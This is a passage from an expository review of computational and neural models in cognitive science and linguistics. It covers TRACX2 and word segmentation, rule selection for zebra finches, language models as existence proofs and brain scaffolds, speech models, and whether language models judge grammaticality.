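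Researchers have made the most progress on the request to explain how networks perform apparently symbolic computations. Early attempts were weak. Christiansen and Curtin showed that their network's hidden units responded differently to the two patterns, but Marcus replied that internal differences mean little unless they affect the output. He added that with 80 hidden units and four test items, even a statistically significant difference may not mean much. Yang and colleagues, and Li and Webb, answered the first objection by changing the internal activity and showing that the network's answer changed. Li and Webb's results also show that two networks with the same score can work quite differently inside. Their networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without symbol-like roles, then developed them when training continued long after the networks had become accurate.

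### Five uses for a model

The review covers models that came after an experiment. In *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science*, Zuidema, French and colleagues (2019) argue that models can help at every stage of research. They complain that modelling can look like a separate field, "hungry for data but seldom giving something back". They give examples of five uses: formalising theories, generating stimuli, visualising data, selecting between models and exploring the space of hypotheses.

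Their example of formalisation is word segmentation, the process by which infants find words in a stream of syllables without pauses. One theory is that infants track how likely each syllable is to follow the last, and hear a boundary where that probability is low. Another is that they remember frequent pairs as chunks and build larger chunks from them. Franco and Destrebecqz (2012), in *Chunking or not chunking?*, note that these theories are hard to tell apart because they make similar predictions.

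Zuidema and colleagues compare a working model of each theory. The simple recurrent network represents the first because it predicts the next item. For the second, they use TRACX2, a network that takes in two items together and is trained to reproduce both. It reproduces them well only if they have often appeared together in its input. When it does, it carries a compressed version of the pair forward as a single unit. Otherwise, it discards most of that version and starts again.

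The two networks differ on pairs like "ez" in written French, where "e" is followed by "z" only 3% of the time but "z" is preceded by "e" 84% of the time. A network that predicts forwards finds almost no link between the two letters. TRACX2 learns the pair as a whole, so it doesn't matter which letter predicts the other. Adults and infants can use backward probabilities to find words. When modellers tested both networks on such data, TRACX2 succeeded and the simple recurrent network failed.

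This is good evidence against a learner that only predicts forwards, but weaker evidence against the theory that infants track probabilities, because they might track them in both directions. Writing the program meant specifying a direction, which the verbal theory did not require.

Computers can also help before an experiment begins. For a study of how Spanish speakers segment an artificial language, researchers needed eight invented words whose syllable pairs were rare in Spanish, with no syllable used twice. The 336 candidate words could form more than three quadrillion sets of eight. A simple search program found a suitable set by abandoning each partial set as soon as it broke a requirement. The paper also describes a network that compresses recordings of birdsong syllables from 1,024 numbers to two, so that each syllable can be plotted as a point on a map. The network can also turn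 any point back into a sound, which gives researchers smoothly varying syllables to play to birds.

### Working out which rule each bird used

Model selection means scoring several candidate explanations against the same data. The main example is *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures* (2009), a study of zebra finches by van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues, including Zuidema. It tested the birds on the pattern AⁿBⁿ, in which some number of A's is followed by the same number of B's. Linguists care about this pattern because sentences such as "the man the woman saw left" have a similar structure, with two nouns and then two verbs. A 2006 study led by Timothy Gentner had reported that starlings could learn it.

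Eight finches learned to distinguish AABB from ABAB, where A and B were types of sound from natural finch song. Pecking after one pattern earned food, and pecking after the other turned the lights out for 15 seconds. When the experimenters switched to new types of sound, seven birds had to learn the task again, so they had probably learned something about the original sounds. The eighth, bird 574, kept telling the patterns apart.

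The experimenters then played unrewarded test songs to four of the birds. The table shows how many times bird 574 pecked per 30 songs and the number predicted by each of two rules.

| Song | Peck if the rule is AⁿBⁿ? | Peck if the rule is "ends in BB"? | Pecks per 30 songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | Yes | Yes | 24.5 |
| AAABBB | Yes | Yes | 20.0 |
| AAAABBBB | Yes | Yes | 21.0 |
| BBBB | No | Yes | 23.0 |
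| BAAB | No | No | 9.5 |
| AAAB | No | No | 8.0 |
| AAAA | No | No | 8.0 |
| ABBA | No | No | 1.5 |
| ABAB | No | No | 1.0 |

The two rules differ only on BBBB, and the bird pecked at it almost as often as at AABB. "Ends in BB" fitted this bird best of the rules that van Heijningen and colleagues considered. The best rule for another bird was whether the song began with AA, and for the remaining two it was whether AA occurred anywhere. Those two had earned food for ABAB, and they pecked at nearly everything that did not contain AA. This fits Levelt's suggestion that learners may acquire constraints on what is allowed instead of rules for producing sequences.

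To score a rule, the method assumes that a bird follows it except for occasional mistakes, which happen with probability ε. Each response then has probability

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{rule}) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if the response fits the rule} \\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The likelihood of a rule is the product of the probabilities it gives to each response. If *k* out of *n* responses fit the rule, its likelihood is (1 − ε)^*k* × ε^(*n* − *k*). For example, if ε is 0.1 and a bird makes 20 responses, a rule that matches 18 of them has a likelihood of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. A rule that matches 12 has a likelihood of 0.9¹² × 0.1⁸, or about 3 in a billion. Each extra match multiplies the likelihood by 9, so the first rule's likelihood is about 530,000 times that of the second.

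That factor depends heavily on ε. If each rule has its best-fitting error rate, the weaker rule gets an ε of 0.4 and its likelihood rises to about 1.4 in a million. The better rule still has the higher likelihood, but only by a factor of about 1,000. The method also compares only the rules on the list. "Ends in BB" doesn't explain why bird 574 pecked several times more often at AAAA than at ABBA, so the bird may have used a mixture of rules or one that nobody thought of.

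The method's main advantage is that it treats each bird separately. Gentner's team had reported averages across starlings, and van Heijningen and colleagues argue that such averages can hide the different simple strategies of individual birds. They conclude that it remains unclear whether starlings can detect the pattern. They say this is also unclear for people in similar experiments, who might just be counting. Gentner later co-wrote *Five Ways*, which presents the finch study as an example to follow.

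Ravignani, Westphal-Fitch and colleagues (2015), in *More than one way to see it*, used the same approach with ten keas (a species of parrot) and ten pigeons, which chose between rows of coloured tiles. All the birds did better than chance, but none convincingly mastered the intended pattern. The keas mostly kept to a few rules, while each pigeon used its own mixture.

### Exploring grammars for a single word

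A list of rules can leave out the right one, so *Five Ways* also describes a program that searches a very large space of possible grammars. The paper's example is the ABB word "vefefe". Each grammar gets a score for brevity, based on how many symbols it takes to write down, and another for fit, based on how many more symbols it takes to specify the word given the grammar.

- A grammar that stores every word exactly as it sounds is very short, but it needs all six sounds of "vefefe".
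- A grammar with a rule that copies the last syllable takes 6 symbols, and then only needs the four sounds of "vefe".
- A grammar that has memorised "ve" and "fe" as a prefix and a suffix needs nothing more to produce the word, but takes 22 symbols.

Which grammar is best depends on how much a learner values brevity over fit, which researchers usually don't know. The program therefore keeps every grammar that no other grammar beats on both scores, a set called the Pareto front. With one training word, the front contains quite different grammars. With three, it bends sharply at the copying rule, so this rule is the best choice for a wide range of learners. This is roughly what one would expect, since the rule takes 6 symbols to write and saves 2 per word. Experimenters can use the front to choose training words that point clearly to the rule they want to study.

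This improves on Frank and Tenenbaum's Bayesian model, which had to leave out a rule that merely lists the training triplets. Here, memorising is allowed but heavily penalised. The result still depends on the modellers' notation, in which copying a syllable carries only a small penalty because a symbol can stand for any syllable. The debate started over whether people have anything like that symbol.

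### Five criteria and three segmentation models

Zuidema and colleagues write that most useful models meet at least five criteria:

1. They rest on principles that researchers think underlie the phenomenon.
2. They reproduce the existing data qualitatively.
3. They give an explanation that people can understand.
4. They make testable predictions about new data.
5. Researchers can change their parameters and derive further predictions from the results.

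Only the second criterion is about fitting data, and it is easy enough that most of the early networks would meet it. The fourth and fifth criteria are more demanding. TRACX2 does well on them because it predicts what should happen with longer words or larger vocabularies, and experimenters have tested these predictions. Mareschal and French could also closely match how chunking develops between 2 and 8 months of age by changing how fast the model learns.

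The first criterion is harder to apply. Zuidema and colleagues admit that modellers cannot always support their design choices with independent evidence. They call this vulnerability a strength, because a program at least makes the choices explicit. An explicit choice can still be arbitrary, though, and a model may fit the data because of it. It is also uncertain which phenomenon the models explain. In *Editors' Review and Introduction*, which introduces the special issue containing *Five Ways*, ten Cate, Gervain and colleagues (2020) say it remains to be seen whether infants learn their native grammar with the mechanisms that these laboratory experiments reveal. Zuidema was one of the issue's editors.

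*Five Ways* describes one comparison of models as unsettled. In 2010, Michael Frank and colleagues had adults listen to artificial languages and then choose between a word and a sequence that crossed a word boundary. They varied the length of the sentences, the amount of speech and the size of the vocabulary, and correlated each model's accuracy with people's. Alhama and Zuidema (2017), in *Segmentation as Retention and Recognition*, later added their model, R&R, to the comparison. R&R processes every short stretch of syllables and is more likely to recognise a stretch the more often it has recognised it before. If it doesn't recognise a stretch, it may store it, and is more likely to do so if the stretch is short.

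| Model | Sentence length | Amount of speech | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.98 |
| Bayesian model with forgetting (best version on average) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| TRACX (the network behind TRACX2) | 0.92 | Not reported | 0.97 |
| R&R | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

R&R has the highest correlations, but that doesn't show it is the best model. Alhama and Zuidema acknowledge a risk of overfitting, because they fitted its four free parameters to the same data they used to evaluate it. The other modellers seem to have done this too. Correlation also ignores the level of performance, so a model that was 20 percentage points too accurate in every condition could still score 1. And the models rank differently on the other criteria. Alhama and Zuidema say it is hard to tell which part of TRACX produces its success with vocabulary size, whereas R&R has a parameter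 for vocabulary size. But TRACX2 is strongest on new data, and their paper doesn't test R&R on any.

Better data might distinguish between the models. Alhama, Scha and Zuidema (2015), in *How should we evaluate models of segmentation in artificial language learning?*, argue that all the models they considered have enough free parameters to reproduce any average accuracy. They instead presented people with one sequence at a time and asked whether it was a word of the language and how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 7. People rated some sequences that crossed a word boundary above some of the real words. This counts against any model that must end up with all the real words strongest in memory. R&R can produce such a ranking, but Alhama and Zuidema's first attempt to evaluate it item by item was inconclusive.

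## What neural models can show about human language and cognition

Modellers designed TRACX2 and R&R to explain how people find words. Zuidema's group now mostly studies networks that engineers built to produce text or transcribe speech, without aiming to make them resemble a human mind. These networks do badly on the first of the five criteria for a useful model, so it is less obvious what anyone could learn about people from them.

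On its research page at Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, the group names two ways AI research can "give back" to linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. AI models can serve as scaffolds for building models that predict brain recordings. They can also serve as existence proofs, showing how a network of neurons might carry out a cognitive function. Neither use assumes that the AI model works the way a person does.

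In a 2025 post on Bluesky, Zuidema asked what language models show about people, and called it "lazy" to answer that they show nothing because they are so large.

### Existence proofs and scaffolds

In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that makes it happen. An existence proof gives only a how-possibly explanation.

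Their main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of counter on a grid and moved them by a simple rule, such as moving a counter when fewer than a third of its neighbours were of its own type. Segregated neighbourhoods emerged. This undermined the belief that segregation requires strong racist preferences, although the grid was not a realistic city and the model could not show why any real city is segregated.

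A neural model can refute the claim that Y is impossible without X by doing Y without X. Linguists have made many such claims. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, for example, children hear too little evidence to learn complex grammar without strong innate biases about language. Marcus's claim that learners need variables to extend ABA to new syllables has the same form, which is why he argued so hard that the successful networks contained variables after all.

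Zuidema seems right that a model's size alone doesn't determine whether it counts against these claims, since size matters for only some of them. A model that learns hierarchical grammar from strings of words is a counterexample to the claim that no learner could, however much text it was trained on. But a model trained on trillions of words can't refute a claim about what a child could learn from a child's input.

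The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child receives (100 million words or fewer), tests the claim about children more directly. Some entries did about as well as much larger models on tests of grammar and understanding. However, many of the best entries went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times, which no child does.

Even a perfect proof that Y is possible without X would not show that people do Y without X. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss Philip Resnik's comparison of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, with dolphins, which use echoes. Sharks show that an animal can hunt without echolocation, but not that dolphins do. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could examine, because they would have to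 rethink what catching prey requires.

Suzuki and Sugawara hold that a model can give a how-actually explanation only if it takes the same kind of input as people, predicts their behaviour broadly, and has internal workings that correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current language models do not meet these conditions, though they treat the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations as a matter of degree.

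The scaffold approach concerns the brain more directly. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read or hear sentences, give a model the same sentences, and use the model's internal activity to predict the recordings. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models could predict a substantial part of the brain's response. But even untrained models could predict some of it, and in 2024 Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data and argued that simple variables such as sentence length and word position accounted for much of that success. A model can therefore predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

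Comparing several models on the same sentences is a better test, because sentence length is then the same for every model. Zuidema's group reported in 2024 that, in one such comparison, the models that represented syntax more accurately also resembled brain activity more closely.

### What speech models add

Futrell and Mahowald's article *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries. They argue that language models show how a system very different from the ones linguists had imagined can learn and represent linguistic structure, but that these models do not replace linguistic theories. In one of the commentaries, *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2025) agree that networks built for technology can provide insights into human language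 and serve as proofs of concept for ideas that were previously hard to formalise. However, they object that Futrell and Mahowald concentrate on text.

Listeners have to find the sounds and words in a continuous signal, whereas text models receive language already divided into units. Text also leaves out most intonation. "Do you like coffee or tea?" can be a yes-or-no question or a request to choose, and in speech the intonation shows which. Conversely, English spelling distinguishes "sun" from "son", which sound the same. De Heer Kloots and colleagues conclude that text models solve a different problem from the one speakers and listeners face. They do not think attaching a speech recogniser to a text model would fix this, because everything would still have to pass through text.

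Some newer models learn from speech recordings without transcripts. Researchers have found that these models come to represent speech sounds, words and tone. Earlier networks, such as the 1986 TRACE model of speech perception, had their categories built in. The findings from the newer models show that a learner can find structure in speech without ready-made categories.

In 2024 de Heer Kloots and Zuidema tested the speech model Wav2Vec2 the way psychologists test listeners. They synthesised a series of sounds that changed gradually from "l" to "r" and placed them in contexts where English allows only "l", only "r" or neither. For example, English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". People tend to hear an ambiguous sound as whichever one their language allows, and the model's internal activity showed the same bias. It emerged in the early layers of the part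 of the network that combines information across time. Training the model to transcribe speech strengthened the bias, but models trained only on recordings had it too. Nobody had built in a rule against "tl", so training on speech was enough to produce the bias in this network, though people may acquire it differently.

The objection about the size of the training data also largely doesn't apply to speech models. De Heer Kloots and colleagues write that most of the findings they cite come from models trained on less than 1,000 hours of speech. At 150 words a minute, that is at most about 9 million words, well within what a child hears.

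They also cite a finding that models trained on music or environmental sounds were more human-like at detecting algebraic patterns in sequences of tones or syllables than models trained on speech alone. Alhama and Zuidema had left open whether learning something unrelated could prepare a network for the ABA patterns in the infant experiment, and this finding suggests that it could. It also suggests that some of what helps people learn language may come from a general system for perceiving sound.

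De Heer Kloots and colleagues also want engineers to try networks whose connections work equally well in both directions, so that speaking and understanding draw on the same knowledge. Small networks of this kind can predict how the sounds of a language spread apart over its history, but the researchers admit that such networks have only handled toy problems. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald include audio among the directions they want research to take, so the two sides disagree more about priorities than about principles.

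### Whether language models can judge grammar

Zuidema is more sceptical about the standard test of a language model's grammar. The test uses minimal pairs, nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP-NL, a 2025 dataset that Zuidema helped create, contains 84 types of Dutch minimal pair covering 22 grammatical phenomena, with human acceptability ratings and reading times.

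In posts about the paper, Zuidema (2025) wrote that language models are "surprisingly weak at judging grammaticality". People's ratings correlate quite strongly with the difference between a model's scores for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair, but Zuidema called this "the wrong measure" because it does not measure a model's abilities "in the wild". Outside a test, sentences do not come in such pairs.

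An invented example shows how a model can get every pair right and still be poor at judging single sentences. Suppose it gives these probabilities:

| Pair | Grammatical version | Ungrammatical version |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks / The dog bark | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The judge yawns / The judge yawn | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹³ |
| The ocelot sneezes / The ocelot sneeze | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The abbot yodels / The abbot yodel | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁹ |

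The grammatical version is 100 times as probable in every pair, so the model scores 100%. But "The dog bark" is ten times as probable as "The judge yawns". If we use one probability cutoff and call every sentence above it grammatical, we can classify at most five of the eight sentences correctly, while guessing would get four.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that this is what we should expect even from a model that has learned the grammar. In their account, a speaker chooses a message *m* with probability *P(m)* and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with some small probability ε. If there are *K* possible errors, then for a pair that differs by one error

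$$P(\text{grammatical}) \approx (1-\varepsilon)\,P(m), \qquad P(\text{ungrammatical}) \approx \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,P(m)$$

Dividing one by the other cancels *P(m)* and leaves *K*/ε, which is 100 if ε is 0.1 and *K* is 10. The comparison within a pair therefore isolates grammar, but *P(m)* can vary between pairs by far more than a factor of 100, so it outweighs the effect of grammar. GPT-2, an early language model, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The results fitted its predictions, including that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not paired.

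If a model's probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, that does not show that the model lacks grammar. It does support Zuidema's narrower point that a model can choose correctly between paired sentences without being able to judge sentences one at a time. He was criticising *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024), a reply to Dentella and colleagues, who had asked models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical and concluded that the models could not tell. Hu and colleagues paired each sentence with a minimally different one and compared their probabilities. The models were nearly perfect on every phenomenon except centre embedding (as in "the man the woman saw left"), on which people scored only 47.1%. The more surprising a sentence was compared with the other in its pair,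 the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two versions of GPT-3. But the people had judged each sentence alone, while the models' scores depended on both sentences in the pair.

Another result in the same letter is harder for Zuidema to dismiss. Hu and colleagues gave four models the question that the human participants had answered, showing them one sentence at a time without its twin. The two older models performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the people, by Dentella's own classification of the sentences. The test had only eighty sentences, and answering questions about grammar is a different skill from using it. Still, the result suggests that the weakness lies partly in using raw probability as the measure.

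Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences inside 25 models. They averaged each model's internal activity over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then classified each new sentence on its own, by where its activity fell along that direction. They fitted this classifier, called a probe, to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on 67 sets of English sentences covering many kinds of error. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model and 94.0% for the largest.

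Li and Kim checked that the probe was not just detecting probability by fitting it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This reduced average accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points for any model, which is good evidence that the larger models represent something like grammaticality separately from probability. But a probe counted as successful if it beat one fitted to shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points, so a successful probe could still make many mistakes. The model also might not use the information the probe finds. Zuidema's group was among the first to use such probes, in 2016, and in 2018 it proposed changing a model's internal activity to check whether such findings reflect how the model works.

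Taken together, the evidence supports Zuidema's criticism of the measure more than the claim that models are weak at grammar.

### Models trained on human behaviour

Even a model that matches people's judgments may not explain them, because it learned from what people wrote. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024), which Zuidema co-wrote, examines the order of adjectives. English speakers prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box", and linguists have long disagreed about why. Jumelet and colleagues took 9,396 sentences with two adjectives before a noun and checked whether models gave a higher probability to the original order or the reverse.

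| Method of choosing the order | Original order preferred |
|---|---|
| Largest Pythia model, with the rest of the sentence | 91.7% |
| Largest Pythia model, phrase alone | 88.1% |
| Which order of the two adjectives is more common in the training text | 86.8% |
| More subjective adjective first | 69.3% |

The model predicts adjective order much better than subjectivity, one of the leading explanations. But counting how often each order occurs in the model's training text works nearly as well. Those counts reflect the choices that need explaining, so it would be circular to say that people prefer "large wooden box" because a model trained on their writing predicts it.

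The models also did well on adjective combinations that had not yet appeared in their training data, so they were not just reproducing it. Jumelet and colleagues therefore use them to find out what information helps to predict adjective order, not as a theory of it. They found, for instance, that the rest of the sentence matters, while most theories consider the adjectives in isolation. Linguists could test whether it also affects how people order adjectives.

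### The case against language models in linguistics

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject even this use. In their view, human language is a mental system that builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. Language models calculate probabilities over strings of words, much as the mathematician Andrei Markov did in 1913 with the vowels and consonants in a Pushkin poem.

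This part of their case is weak. As Futrell and Mahowald reply, a system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sound represent more than sound. Probabilistic grammars can also be hierarchical, and the symbol-like mechanisms in Llama do much more than count which words follow which.

Bolhuis and colleagues also point out that one data centre needed 70 megawatts to run 100,000 processors, while a brain uses about 20 watts. That is a reason to doubt that brains work like these machines, but an existence proof doesn't require that they do. Another objection is that children pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them do not, whereas models learn quite differently. That difference would count against a model of how children develop, but not against a demonstration of what a learner can eventually acquire.

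Their best argument is about "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on a word's position in the string rather than on phrase structure. No known human language works like this, and Bolhuis and colleagues hold that children cannot learn such rules. If language models learn them as easily as English, the models cannot explain why human languages are the way they are.

The evidence on this is mixed. A 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, found that every impossible version of English they tried was harder for a model to learn than English. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the hardest version was randomly shuffled words, which is not a language, and that the other differences were small or absent. They also cite a study in which models did equally well on text written backwards. Both sides cite the same 2003 experiment on people. Futrell and Mahowald note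 that the participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one, while Bolhuis and colleagues stress that the participants' brains responded differently to the impossible version.

If Bolhuis and colleagues are right that models have no preference for human-like languages, then models can't explain what human languages have in common. But they would be a stronger existence proof against the claim that nobody could learn English without such a preference, provided that they really do learn English. The objection could still succeed if they don't. Suzuki and Sugawara describe one study in which many models did poorly on several complex constructions, and another in which models trained to follow instructions handled some of the same constructions well.

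Evidence about how people read bears more directly on Zuidema's other proposed use, the scaffold. People slow down at unexpected words, so researchers use a model's probabilities to predict reading times. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that these predictions greatly underestimate how much people slow down at garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure ("The horse raced past the barn fell"). Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen argue that recent models have become too good at predicting words to be good models of readers. The models retain far more of what they were trained on than people do, and more of the preceding text, so they can easily predict words that people find hard to predict.

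These differences do not affect existence proofs, which are not claims about how people read. They do mean that researchers cannot choose a scaffold just because it is the most capable model available. If a model predicts too little reading difficulty, it might lack a process that readers have, or its memory might be better than theirs. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by limiting the model's memory and checking whether its predictions improve, for example against the Dutch reading times in BLiMP-NL.
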